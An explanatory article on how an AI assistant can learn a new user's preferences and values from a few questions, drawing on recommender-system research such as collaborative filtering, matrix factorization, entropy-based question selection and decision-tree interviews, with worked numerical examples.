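# Personalizing an AI assistant's values from a handful of questions to a new user

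## What does an assistant need to learn about a new user?

Personalizing an AI assistant means fitting its answers to the individual user. Two patients might ask a chatbot the same medical question. One is anxious and wants plain words and some reassurance, while the other wants the clinical terms and has no strong feelings about tone. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models discover such preferences, uses a similar pair to show that a medically correct reply can still fail the person who reads it. Neither patient says which kind of answer would help. Many people would not think to say, and some could not put it into words.

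An assistant has no earlier conversations with a new user to draw on. Engineers call serving a user without any data about them a cold start. The assistant can ask questions to learn what the user prefers, which is called preference elicitation. But questions take time, and most people will put up with only a few before they want their answer. The assistant therefore has to learn more from each reply than its literal content, usually by comparing the new user with earlier ones.

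### Predicting one person from others

Recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products, met this problem long before chatbots did. An early example, the computer librarian Grundy, gave each reader a short interview, assigned the reader to a "stereotype" and recommended books from a list its programmers had written for that stereotype (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011, *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*). In the 1990s researchers began to use other people's ratings instead of hand-written lists. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a system for Usenet, a network of discussion boards, in which readers scored articles from 1 to 5. It relied on the premise that people who agreed about past articles will probably agree about new ones. Predicting one person's preferences from those of people who answered or rated similarly is called collaborative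 filtering.

The data form a table of people and items. Most cells in a real table are empty, and to predict is to fill them in. Here is a toy version with four users and four films:

| | War film | Courtroom drama | Slapstick comedy | Romantic comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | ? |
| Chloe | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Ben has not seen the romantic comedy. The GroupLens method first correlates Ben's ratings with each other person's, using only the films that both have rated. Ben's scores fall in step with Ana's, so that correlation is +1. They run exactly opposite to Chloe's, which gives −1. All three people average 3 over the first three films. Ana rated the romantic comedy one point below that average and Chloe one point above it. The prediction starts from Ben's own average and adds the other two deviations, each multiplied by its correlation:

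3 + [(+1)(2 − 3) + (−1)(4 − 3)] / (1 + 1) = 2

Chloe's enthusiasm counts against the film here, because Ben tends to dislike what Chloe likes.

Dev has not rated any films, which is known as the cold-start problem. With no ratings to correlate, the system can use only the average score of each film: about 3.3 for the war film, 3 for the courtroom drama, 2.7 for the slapstick comedy and 3 for the romantic comedy. Ekstrand and colleagues describe this as treating the newcomer as an average user. The system would offer Dev the war film, which is a fine choice if Dev resembles Ana and the worst one available if Dev resembles Chloe. Nobody in the table has tastes that match the averages. Similarly, the four people who tried an early version of GroupLens at the University of Minnesota reported that the predictions came to match their interests fairly closely, but only after a start-up interval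 in which the scores were not very useful.

### Latent factors

A later family of methods gets more out of each rating. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain how to summarize every user by a short list of numbers, learned from the ratings of many users. These are latent factors, and a typical system has 20 to 100 of them. Each film gets a list of the same length. Nobody decides beforehand what the numbers stand for. Some turn out to track something recognizable, such as comedy against drama, and others have no meaning that a person can make out. The predicted rating is

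r = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

where μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far the film sits above or below that average, and bᵤ is how generous or harsh the user is. The last term takes the film's list qᵢ and the user's list pᵤ, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. In the paper's example the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above it, and Joe is a critical viewer who scores 0.3 below it. Before any account of Joe's particular tastes, the estimate is 3.9. For a newcomer both bᵤ and pᵤ are unknown. Setting them to zero gives 4.2, and every newcomer gets the same 4.2.

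With μ set to 3 and the two offsets ignored, a single factor reproduces all eleven known ratings in the toy table. The film values are +1 for the war film, 0 for the courtroom drama, −1 for the slapstick comedy and −0.5 for the romantic comedy. The user values are 2 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −2 for Chloe. Ben's missing rating is then predicted to be 2.5, slightly more than the 2 above, because in this model Ben's tastes are a milder version of Ana's, while a correlation ignores how strong a taste is.

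If Dev answers only one question and gives the slapstick comedy a 5, the factor that fits, with the film numbers held fixed, is −2. The model then predicts 1 for the war film and 4 for the romantic comedy. It would fill in the whole row from that one answer even if Dev had clicked the wrong button. To avoid inferring too much from so little data, Koren and colleagues add a penalty, λ times the squared size of the factors, to the squared error that the system minimizes. With λ set to 1, Dev's factor shrinks from −2 to −1, and the prediction for the war film rises from 1 to 2. The penalty acts as a population prior, an assumption about people in general, and its influence decreases as a user's own ratings accumulate.

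The example also shows that some questions are useless. Everyone in the table gives the courtroom drama a 3, so the system would have learned nothing from Dev's opinion of it. The choice of questions therefore matters at least as much as their number.

### From films to answers

For an assistant, the films become ways of responding, such as brief or thorough, formal or chatty, built around an analogy or around a proof. The ratings become a user's answers to questions or reactions to earlier replies. Li and colleagues use a format close to the film table, listing for each user and problem the attributes of a reply that matter, the direction the user prefers on each one, and a weight for each attribute's importance. The weights add up to 1. The anxious patient might give empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain wording a weight of 0.3. A reply rated 4 out of 5 for empathy and 2 for wording would score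 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

Besides the manner of its replies, an assistant can adapt to facts about the user and to the user's values. These three are worth distinguishing because mistakes about them look different and are discovered in different ways.

Facts about the user, such as their job, location, or current medication, have right answers that the user can usually give when asked. If the assistant has one wrong, the user can correct it in a sentence.

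Response preferences are what a user wants in an answer, such as length, tone, rigor or examples. No outside fact determines which preferences are correct, but the user can tell immediately whether a reply meets them, such as whether it is too long.

Values are priorities that a person brings to many situations, such as security, tradition or independence. They matter most when advice is open to dispute. For example, a user might ask whether to take a better job in a distant city while a parent grows frail. Even if the assistant knows facts such as the salary and the parent's health, and that the user prefers short replies, its recommendation depends on how the user ranks independence against family duty. If the assistant guesses that ranking wrongly, the advice may still read well, and the user has no easy way to notice that the guess influenced it.

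Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) build on the same distinction in *VISTA*, a method for steering a language model with a person's survey answers. They argue that a choice between two replies is a signal about the task it came from, while a person's priorities among values hold across situations, so a system need not relearn them for each request. Their model takes the statements a respondent chose, such as "religion is important in my life" or its opposite, and condenses them into 32 numbers, which play the same role as latent factors do for films. The design relies heavily on values staying stable across tasks. If they are only loosely stable, a profile drawn from a survey on religion and politics may be of little help with the job in the distant city.

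### Where the comparison with films is weak

Thousands of people have rated the same title in a film service's fixed catalogue, but an assistant writes each reply afresh, so nobody has already rated it. GroupLens had this problem on a smaller scale, since it could not make predictions about an article that nobody had read. One way around this is to rate features instead of whole items. Koren and colleagues describe how the radio service Pandora did this for music. Trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of characteristics, so the service had a description of a new song before anyone had rated it. The attributes in *PrefDisco* describe replies in a similar way. Xu and colleagues use a model that scores a numerical representation of the text instead of looking an item up by its place in a list. The model can therefore score sentences that were never in its training data, though those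 scores may be wrong.

Poor medical or financial advice can also do far more harm than a bad film recommendation, and the person may not find out for years. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker et al., 2004) estimates that a bad video recommendation wastes $3 and two or three hours of an evening. Missing a good film does almost no harm, and the paper attributes much of the success of film recommenders to these low stakes. It also warns against judging an algorithm on data from a domain whose risks and benefits are very different from those of its intended use. By that standard, good results on films are weak evidence that a method will work for advice.

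A person's wishes also change with the task. Alice, a character in Li and colleagues' paper, wants precise terminology when she studies for a medical exam and plain language when she has a medical emergency. A single stored preference for technical answers would serve her badly in the emergency. Resnick and colleagues had already noticed that two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so they kept a separate table of ratings for each discussion group. An assistant that kept a separate table for each kind of task would have to learn even a long-standing user's preferences from scratch whenever they brought a new kind of problem.

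### How assistants learn about users in late 2026

Commercial assistants rely mainly on memory and settings. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can also write custom instructions about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Changes to these instructions affect only future conversations.

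Other controls deal with style. OpenAI offers a default personality and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate menus that let the user choose More, Default or Less for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. OpenAI states that a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates, but in its own sample replies the choice of personality also somewhat changes the answer. One sample user, whose message has gone unanswered for an hour, asks whether they are overthinking it. The Friendly and Candid versions answer that they probably are, while the Efficient version replies that the silence supports no conclusion.

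Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual users of its assistant Claude. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude remembers details such as a user's role, projects and communication preferences, but it does not store sensitive topics, including health, religious beliefs and politics, unless the user opts in. There are good privacy reasons for that default, but it means Claude's memory holds plenty of facts and response preferences while leaving out some of the clearest evidence of a user's values. OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information if the user shares it.

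None of this helps much in a first conversation. Memory is empty unless the user has imported it from another service, and the style menus stay on Default until the user changes them.

### How researchers score the results

Studies on films mostly report mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted rating and the one the user gave. If Ben watches the romantic comedy and gives it a 3, the correlation method was off by 1 and the factor model by 0.5. Precision is the share of recommended items that the user turns out to like, so if a user likes four of ten recommended films, precision is 40 percent. Researchers usually compute both on stored ratings, which takes little time or money. Herlocker and colleagues point out that such a test can check only the items a user happened to rate and cannot establish whether people would prefer using the system.

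For assistants, Li and colleagues measure a reply as a share of what full information would have achieved:

100 × (score after asking − score of a generic reply) / (score with all preferences known − score of a generic reply)

If a generic reply scores 3, a fully informed one 4.5, and the reply after a few questions 3.6, the result is 40. A negative result means the questions left the user worse off than no personalization would have. Each model is compared with its own fully informed reply, so a model that makes poor use of complete information can still get a result close to 100. When the fully informed reply scores only slightly higher than the generic one, small differences in score also produce large differences in the result. The test covers only communication preferences, and a program answers the assistant's questions in place of a person.

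## Which questions should come first, and how many are enough?

A good question has to be divisive, meaning that different people answer it differently, and answerable, meaning that the new user has an answer. The question about the courtroom drama in the toy table isn't divisive, because everyone answers it alike. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of a question that fails each requirement. A food recommender learns little by asking whether a new user likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do. A travel recommender learns little by asking whether the user liked Burkina Faso, because most people have never been there.

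An assistant's first questions should likewise be ones that users can answer and that different users answer differently. Almost everyone would say yes to "Do you want accurate replies?" And a beginner in statistics cannot say whether they want Bayesian or frequentist explanations, even though that question would sharply divide statisticians.

### How much a question can teach

The usual measure of divisiveness is entropy, which puts a number on how uncertain an answer is before it arrives. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

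H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A question that everyone answers the same way has 0 bits of entropy, while a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly has 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. A rating from 1 to 5 can reach log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if all five scores are equally common.

Entropy describes only the people who answer. To allow for those who cannot, multiply it by the chance of getting an answer, which gives the expected number of bits from asking. Here are three invented questions about films:

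| Film | Like/dislike split | Entropy (bits) | Share who can answer | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and widely loved | 95/5 | 0.29 | 90% | 0.26 |
| Obscure and divisive | 50/50 | 1.00 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Fairly well known, somewhat divisive | 60/40 | 0.97 | 60% | 0.58 |

The 60/40 film is the best choice by a wide margin, although it is neither the most divisive of the three nor the best known. Even the film that almost everyone loves is a better choice than the obscure one, which nine in ten people could not rate. The calculation assumes that the new user resembles earlier users in what they have seen and how they judge it.

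Entropy ignores the distance between scores, so a film that half the audience rates 4 and half rates 5 has the same entropy as one that half rates 1 and half rates 5. Counting 4 and 5 as "like" and everything lower as "dislike" fixes this but loses some detail. Entropy is also misleading when a film has few ratings. Rashid and colleagues point out that a film with only two ratings, a 1 and a 5, has high entropy but is of little use for finding similar users.

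### The MovieLens experiments

Rashid and colleagues tested these ideas on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by their research group, GroupLens, at the University of Minnesota. They compared several ways of choosing the films that a newcomer sees at sign-up:

- Random: any film in the catalogue, with equal chance.
- Classique, the site's existing method: one film per page from a hand-made list of popular titles, and the rest at random.
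- Popularity: the films with the most ratings first.
- Pure entropy: the films with the highest entropy first, ignoring everyone who had not rated them.
- Popularity times entropy: the expected-bits score, with the number of ratings standing in for the chance of an answer.
- Item-item: as soon as the user has rated something, other films that the same people tend to have seen.

Choosing films by entropy alone failed in a pilot before the main live test. Two users each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate.

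Multiplying popularity by entropy selected almost the same films as popularity alone, because the number of ratings varies far more from film to film than entropy does. For the live test, the researchers therefore replaced the number of ratings with its logarithm. For example, a film with 10,000 ratings and an entropy of 1.5 would score 15,000 under the plain product, while a film with 2,000 ratings and an entropy of 2.2 would score 4,400. With base-10 logarithms, the scores become 6.0 and 7.3, so the less popular film ranks higher. However, the new score no longer measures expected bits, and users are shown more films they have not seen.

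The researchers first ran an offline test, replaying the sign-up process on stored data from 7,335 users who had each rated at least 200 films. The data covered 4,117 films and more than 2.7 million ratings. For each user, the program hid every rating, simulated showing 30, 45, 60 or 90 films, and revealed the stored ratings for any the user had rated. It then predicted the user's remaining ratings from the revealed ones. The researchers counted how many films each user could rate and computed the mean absolute error of the predictions.

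Popularity times entropy had the lowest error, with popularity close behind. Pure entropy did worst on both measures. It tended to select films that few people had seen, so there were few ratings to predict from.

Item-item was by far the best method at finding films that users could rate, but its predictions were poor. With 57 ratings, its error was about the same as the random method's with eight. The average user had rated roughly 9 percent of the catalogue, so 90 random films would yield about eight ratings. The researchers think the item-item questions were too much alike. If a user rates one *Star Trek* film, the method shows the others next because people who saw that one also saw them. A fan rates them all highly, so the ratings repeat the same information about the user. Eight random films come from different parts of the catalogue. People also mostly watch films they expect to enjoy,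 and the average MovieLens rating is close to 4, so a method that looks for films the user has seen may collect plenty of likes and few dislikes.

An assistant could make the same mistake. A programmer could answer ten questions in a row about code formatting, and the assistant would still have no information about how that person wants to hear about a medical diagnosis.

This test favors some methods over others. The cutoff of 200 ratings leaves only very active users. MovieLens had also recommended popular films more often, which gave them more ratings, so replaying the data gives an advantage to any method that relies on popularity.

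In the live test, 351 people joined MovieLens over ten days. The site showed each of them pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. Those who agreed to take part in an experiment got one of three methods, and those who declined got Classique.

| Method | Newcomers | Gave up | Share who gave up | Average pages, among those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 91 | 10 | 11% | 1.9 |
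| Item-item | 92 | 10 | 11% | 2.3 |
| Log popularity times entropy | 92 | 13 | 14% | 4.0 |
| Classique | 76 | 16 | 21% | 7.0 |

More than 90 percent of the people who finished with the popularity or item-item method needed five pages or fewer. But every method except popularity had at least one user who went through more than 200 films, which the averages don't show. The averages also leave out the 49 people who gave up, some of whom probably had the hardest time.

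The difference between ten and thirteen dropouts is too small to mean much. A larger share of the Classique group dropped out, but those people had already turned down the experiment and may have been less patient to begin with. The page counts are firmer evidence. A newcomer went through about 70 films to find ten to rate under Classique, compared with about 19 under popularity.

Item-item did not beat popularity here, even though it had found far more films that people could rate in offline tests. It needs at least one rating before it can personalize anything, so its advantage began on the second page, when most people had nearly finished. Choosing questions based on earlier answers therefore has little time to help in a very short interview.

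Rashid and colleagues conclude that popularity balances effort and accuracy well, that combining it with entropy improves accuracy but takes users more effort, and that item-item takes less effort but is less accurate. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on effort, because they could not measure prediction error for people who had just signed up and had to rely on the offline test. That test also used the plain product of popularity and entropy, while the new users saw the logarithmic version. The study therefore doesn't show whether the users who looked through two extra pages got better predictions in return.

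Rashid, Karypis and Riedl (2008), in *Learning Preferences of New Users in Recommender Systems*, extended the work with more information-theoretic strategies, which they tested in simulations and on live users. Entropy0, one of the measures researchers now use, includes answerability in the entropy calculation. *Toward Active Learning in Cross-domain Recommender Systems* (2017) explains that it counts "unknown" as a sixth rating with the value 0. For the three films in the table above, with like, dislike and unknown as the possible answers, Entropy0 is 0.73, 0.57 and 1.55 bits. The order is the same as before, but the numbers are larger because the measure adds the uncertainty about whether the person can answer at all. It therefore treats learning that Dev has not seen a film as being as useful as learning something about Dev's taste, which is usually wrong. Rashid and colleagues had left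 missing ratings out of their 2002 calculation because a person may have avoided a film, never heard of it, or seen it and not bothered to rate it.

Combining the two requirements also works for shopping. *Addressing the Cold User Problem for Model-Based Recommender Systems* compares question strategies on data from the webshop of the Dutch department store de Bijenkorf. PopGini performed best overall. It combines an item's popularity with its Gini impurity, the chance that two randomly chosen ratings of the item differ.

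### Letting each answer choose the next question

Entropy scores each film by itself. But a film can divide people in a way unrelated to their other tastes, and ten films can all divide people in the same way, as the *Star Trek* series does. *Bootstrapping recommender system and method* (Koren, Lempel and Golbandi, 2013), a patent assigned to Yahoo, instead scores a question by how well its answer predicts people's ratings of everything else.

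Suppose four earlier users rated a thriller 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the system could ask a new user about either a western or a musical. Two of the four liked the western and two liked the musical, so both questions have an entropy of 1 bit. The system should ask about the western, because opinions of it predict the thriller ratings. The two users who liked the western both gave the thriller a 5, and the two who disliked it both gave the thriller a 1, so each group's average matches its members' ratings exactly. The two who liked the musical gave the thriller a 5 and a 1, as did the two who disliked it. Both groups therefore average 3, every prediction is off by 2, and the squared errors add up to 16. In practice, the system sums the errors over every film the users have rated.

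The rule can produce a fixed list of questions. The program first picks the film that reduces the error most, then keeps adding the film that reduces it most given those already on the list. Once one *Star Trek* film is on the list, another adds little, so the program is unlikely to pick it.

It can also produce an adaptive interview, in which the next question depends on the answers so far. The patent arranges the interview as a decision tree, where each point stands for a group of earlier users and the starting point stands for all of them. In the patent's example, the system first asks about *The Royal Tenenbaums*, and the new user answers like, dislike or unknown. Someone who likes it gets a question about *Armageddon* next, and the other two answers lead down different branches.

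The program builds the tree from the top:

1. It takes the group of earlier users at the current point and tries out each candidate film as the question.
2. For each candidate it sorts the group into people who gave the film 4 or 5 stars (like), people who gave it 1 to 3 (dislike), and people who did not rate it (unknown).
3. It predicts ratings within each of these smaller groups from the group's averages, and adds up the squared errors.
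4. The film with the smallest total becomes the question, and the program repeats the procedure inside each of the three groups.

When the interview ends, the new user is in a group of people who gave similar answers, and the group's average ratings are the predictions for that user. The user can stop halfway and still get recommendations, because every point in the tree has its own group and averages.

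The groups shrink with every question, so their averages become less reliable. The patent deals with this by pulling each average towards that of the larger group one step up:

prediction = (sum of the group's ratings + λ × prediction one step up) / (number of ratings + λ)

with λ set to 200, for example. If 50 people in the group rate a film 4.5 on average and the prediction one step up is 3.5, the new prediction is (225 + 700) / 250 = 3.7. With 1,000 people it would be 4.3. This works much like the penalty that kept the factor model from reading too much into Dev's single rating.

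Such averages lead to cautious recommendations, since films that everyone likes also do well in most groups. A method suggested in the patent ranks films by the group's rating minus 0.8 times the general average. Suppose the group gives one film 4.6 and everyone gives it 4.5, while another film gets 4.2 from the group and 3.0 from everyone. The scores are 1.0 and 1.8, so the second film ranks higher. The group likes it slightly less than the first, but rates it much further above the general average.

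The method is greedy, meaning it picks the best question at each step without checking whether a weaker one would lead to a much better follow-up. Later researchers combined the tree with matrix factorization. *Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2013) describes the general form, in which each path through the tree leads to a list of latent factors for the user. This helps when a group is so small that nobody in it has seen a particular film. There is then no group average to use, but the factors still give a prediction.

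### When users cannot answer

A tree depends on users' answers, and "unknown" is a very common answer. Sun and colleagues found that the unknown branch often takes more than 80 percent of the users at each split. At that rate, more than half of the users (0.8³ = 0.51) would have given no opinion after three questions. The system would have learned very little about them, and some would have lost patience.

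Koren, Lempel and Golbandi put their own figures on how little an "unknown" is worth. Their patent combines the predictions of several trees and gives each a weight that depends on the user's answers along the way:

weight = (5 × likes + 1 × dislikes + 0.02 × unknowns)²

A path with six "unknown" answers has a weight of about 0.01, while a path with one "like" and five "unknowns" has a weight of 26. Weights like these were chosen by testing which values reduced the error most. A like was considerably more useful than a dislike, and an unknown hardly mattered. Errors were also lower when the user had an opinion about the film in the first question, so the opening question should be one that almost anyone can answer.

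One remedy is to put several questions on the same screen. The patent runs a few trees side by side, which raises the chance that the user recognizes at least one film. Sun and colleagues build a single tree that asks several questions at each point. They code a like as +1, a dislike as −1 and an unknown as 0, multiply each answer by a weight, and add up the results. One screen in their example has *Armageddon* with a weight of 2.8, *Independence Day* with 0.4 and *Being John Malkovich* with −0.3. Someone who likes *Armageddon*, dislikes *Independence Day* and doesn't know *Being John Malkovich* gets 2.8 − 0.4 = 2.4. Someone who knows only *Being John Malkovich* and likes it gets −0.3. A positive total leads to one branch and a negative total to another, so only a user who recognizes none of the films ends up in the middle branch.

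People with quite different answers can land in the same branch of a decision tree, so Sun and colleagues fit a small regression at each point in the tree, using all of the user's earlier answers, instead of taking a simple group average. They report that their method is more accurate than earlier trees and takes less of the user's time.

Some studies don't account for users who can't answer a question. *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering* (2012) tests a method that picks one item at a time for users with three known ratings, and it assumes for simplicity that the user can always rate the item. Such results show how much the answer to a well-chosen question helps, but not how often real people can give one.

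*Active learning algorithm for alleviating the user cold start problem* (De Pessemier, Willems and Martens, 2025) tests an interview built as a tree. For each item, the tree has one branch for people who like it and one for people who cannot rate it. It ignores dislikes because many websites collect only positive signals such as clicks and purchases. The tree passes the likes it collects to an ordinary recommender, which makes the predictions. The experiment tried five different recommenders and compared the tree with an interview that asks about the most popular items. Both interviews had to collect exactly three likes in at most 20 questions.

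The comparison used two datasets. The average user had rated 166 films in the first, a MovieLens collection, and 1.36 events in the second, which came from Publiq, a database of cultural events in Flanders. Each figure below is the share of eight recommendations that matched something the user liked in the stored data, averaged over the five recommenders.

| Data | Share of possible ratings on record | Popular items | Decision tree |
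|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 4.5% | 32% | 49% |
| Publiq events | 0.01% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

With all five recommenders, the tree did better on films and worse on events. De Pessemier and colleagues' explanation is that when people have rated almost nothing, a question about a popular event is much more likely to get an answer, and even an answer that reveals little is more useful than none.

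They then tried both interviews on 50 real people, who took the two in random order without knowing which method was behind each. Each interview led to six recommended events. Participants approved of 52 percent of the recommendations after the tree interview and 49 percent after the popular-items interview, a difference of about nine recommendations out of 300 that was not statistically significant. In a questionnaire about the recommendations, participants slightly preferred the tree interview on most points but rated the suggestions after the popular-items interview marginally better overall. These differences were not statistically significant either.

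The live test used the events data, on which the tree had already lost offline, so it was not a failed repeat of the film result. It also had too few participants to detect a small benefit. Participants had to judge events they had not attended from a description, which De Pessemier and colleagues suspect people cannot do accurately. If so, the real users gave more answers than the simulated ones, but worse ones. The large gain on films comes from a dataset that includes only people with at least 20 ratings, who are much better at answering questions about films than most newcomers.

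### How many answers are enough?

MovieLens asked for ten ratings in 2002 and later for 15, but we can't tell from either number when the answers begin to help. To study this, *Evaluating Recommender Behavior For New Users* (Kluver and Konstan, 2014) took MovieLens users with at least 20 ratings and gave three common algorithms between 1 and 19 of each user's ratings. It compared the algorithms with two simple baselines on eleven measures.

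The first baseline is each film's average rating, which is what Dev got before answering anything. The second adjusts that average for how generously or harshly the user rates films. This improves the predicted scores but shifts them all by the same amount, so the user gets the same recommendations as everyone else.

According to Kluver's account on the GroupLens blog, even the best algorithm needed two or three ratings from a new user to beat the plain average on most measures, and at least four to beat the adjusted average. With fewer ratings, treating the new user as an average person worked better than personalizing.

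The algorithms needed very different numbers of ratings to predict better than the adjusted average. Matrix factorization needed four. A method that compares users with each other, like the GroupLens method for Usenet, needed nine. A method that compares items with each other was still behind after 19. Part of the reason is that correlations based on very few ratings can be extreme. If two people have rated only two films in common, and each gave the two films different scores, their correlation is always exactly +1 or −1, however little else they have in common. Matrix factorization avoids such extremes by penalizing large factors. But it favored popular films and gave the least personalized recommendations of the three. The method that compares users suggested films so obscure that the researchers could not tell whether people would like them.

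Fewer than four questions might be enough if they are well chosen, since the ratings in this test came from people's histories and nobody had picked them for being informative. De Pessemier and colleagues found a large difference on films from only three likes, but they compared two interviews and had no group without one. Their result shows that the choice of questions matters, but not that three answers are better than none.

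Extra questions soon add very little. The patent suggests stopping after six or seven levels of the tree, because further questions improve accuracy only slightly and the user may lose interest. Six questions with three possible answers each can separate up to 3⁶ = 729 groups. Adding more trees also helps only slightly. The patent measures this by root mean square error, which is similar to mean absolute error but counts large mistakes more heavily. On one dataset, five trees reduced the error from 0.9725 to 0.9656, an improvement of less than 1 percent for about five times as many questions. With around 30 trees it was 0.9622, and after that it barely changed.

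For films, then, four to about ten good answers seems a reasonable target. That range probably doesn't carry over to an assistant, because the number depends on how many separate things the system needs to know, and taste in films is one fairly narrow subject. A person's preferences about tone, detail and medical advice may be largely unrelated, in which case each would need its own questions.

### Making the questions easier

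How much effort an interview takes depends on more than the number of questions. Rating 15 films on MovieLens took over five minutes, and some newcomers left before they reached the home page. Another GroupLens post describes a new version of the site, in which the researchers replaced the ratings with a choice among groups of films, each shown with three example titles and three descriptive tags. Picking "Disney animation" is less work than rating *Frozen*, *The Lion King* and *Bambi* separately. The system then treated the newcomer as if they had the typical ratings of experienced users who preferred the same groups.

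The new process took less than half the time, and the people who tried it found their first recommendations more useful. Prediction accuracy fell slightly, because a choice among groups doesn't show how generously someone rates. The recommendations could still improve because misjudging this shifts all of the user's predicted scores up or down together without changing the order of the films, and most users see only the order. A designer who looked only at prediction error would have kept the slower and less helpful interview.

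A system can also ask users to compare items. Loepp, Hussein and Ziegler (2014), in *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, extract latent factors from existing ratings, then repeatedly ask the user to choose between two sets of sample items. In the toy example, one set might contain films near the war film's value of +1, and the other set might contain films near the slapstick comedy's value of −1. Dev could prefer one set without having seen every film. Each choice carries at most 1 bit, compared with up to 2.3 bits for a five-star rating, but the user doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4.

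More detailed answers are not always worth having. De Pessemier and colleagues mention a tree with six branches at each point, one for each of the five star ratings and one for "unknown". Its designers argue that it captures tastes more accurately. But six branches also divide the earlier users into smaller groups, and Sun and colleagues note that people may take longer to answer on a five-star scale than to choose like or dislike.

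Questions about features, such as "Do you like long films?", avoid the problem of unseen titles. Rashid and colleagues left them out because each subject needs its own set, written by someone who knows that subject. They are the natural choice for an assistant, since a new user can usually say whether they want a short answer or a thorough one. It is harder to find questions that divide people and also predict their other preferences. If someone's preference for short answers is unrelated to the tone they like or the examples they find helpful, the assistant learns only that one preference and has to ask about the others.

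## What can be assumed about a user before any answer?

Before a new user has answered anything, a system can learn from earlier users which preferences go together. If most people who want short replies also like a blunt tone, one question covers both. These assumptions form the population prior, which appeared earlier as the penalty in the factor model. Every assistant has a prior of some kind, because its first reply to a new user must have some length and tone.

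### Updating on one answer

Suppose an assistant has two types of user. Type A users, who make up 70 percent, mostly want a recommendation when they ask for advice. Type B users, the other 30 percent, mostly want to see the options and choose for themselves. The assistant asks each new user whether it should simply name the best option, and 80 percent of type A users and 30 percent of type B users say yes.

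Bayes' rule gives the chance that a user who says yes is type A:

P(A | yes) = P(yes | A) × P(A) / P(yes) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 0.86

In a group of 100 users, 56 of the 70 type A users and 9 of the 30 type B users say yes, so 56 of the 65 users who say yes are type A. Of the 35 who say no, 14 are type A, or 40 percent.

The same answer changes what the assistant should expect on questions it never asked. Suppose that 90 percent of type A and 20 percent of type B like short replies. The assistant can average these two figures, weighted by the chance of each type:

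| | Before asking | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of type A | 70% | 86% | 40% |
| Uncertainty about the type (bits) | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Chance that the user likes short replies | 69% | 80% | 48% |

The last row assumes that the two answers are unrelated within each type. If impatient people of both types tend to say yes and to like short replies, the answer is better evidence of preferred reply length than the table shows.

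The question's information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the type. Users answer yes 65 percent of the time and no 35 percent, so the average uncertainty afterwards is 0.65 × 0.58 + 0.35 × 0.97 = 0.72 bits. The gain is 0.88 − 0.72, or about 0.16 bits. A no leaves the assistant less certain than before, but it's still useful because it changes the best guess from A to B.

This question would score 0.93 bits on the entropy measure used for films, since the answers split 65 to 35. Most of that entropy comes from differences between people of the same type, which don't help identify a person's type.

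### Shrinking toward the average

Many preferences are a matter of degree. Suppose users want replies of 200 words on average, and a new user's first answer points to 400. The answer might reflect a lasting preference or just that day's mood, so the best estimate lies between the two numbers:

estimate = average + [n / (n + λ)] × (mean of the user's answers − average)

Here n is the number of answers, and λ is the variance of one person's answers divided by the variance between people. If the two variances are equal, λ is 1, and a single answer of 400 words moves the estimate halfway there, to 300. After four answers that average 400, the estimate reaches 360. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the same calculation halved Dev's factor from −2 to −1.

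A prior can do harm even when its average is right. If the system underestimates how much people differ, λ in the formula is too large, and the system treats real differences between users as noise.

### Forms of prior

The simplest prior is a single average user, as with the film averages Dev got before rating anything. It gives a first guess but doesn't show which preferences go together, so a rating of one film can't improve the predictions for others.

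A mixture of types, like A and B, adds that information. The number of types a system needs depends on the subject. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn people's past ratings into short descriptions of their values, then sorted the people into a few groups that each shared one description. On ratings of toxic conversations, sorting people into two groups kept 60 percent of the useful information in the individual ratings. One group's description mentioned a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's mentioned a strong reaction to negativity. On a survey of American political opinions, two groups kept 51 percent. Eight groups did about as well on both datasets as a separate description for each person. Judgments about hate speech were harder to sort into a few types.

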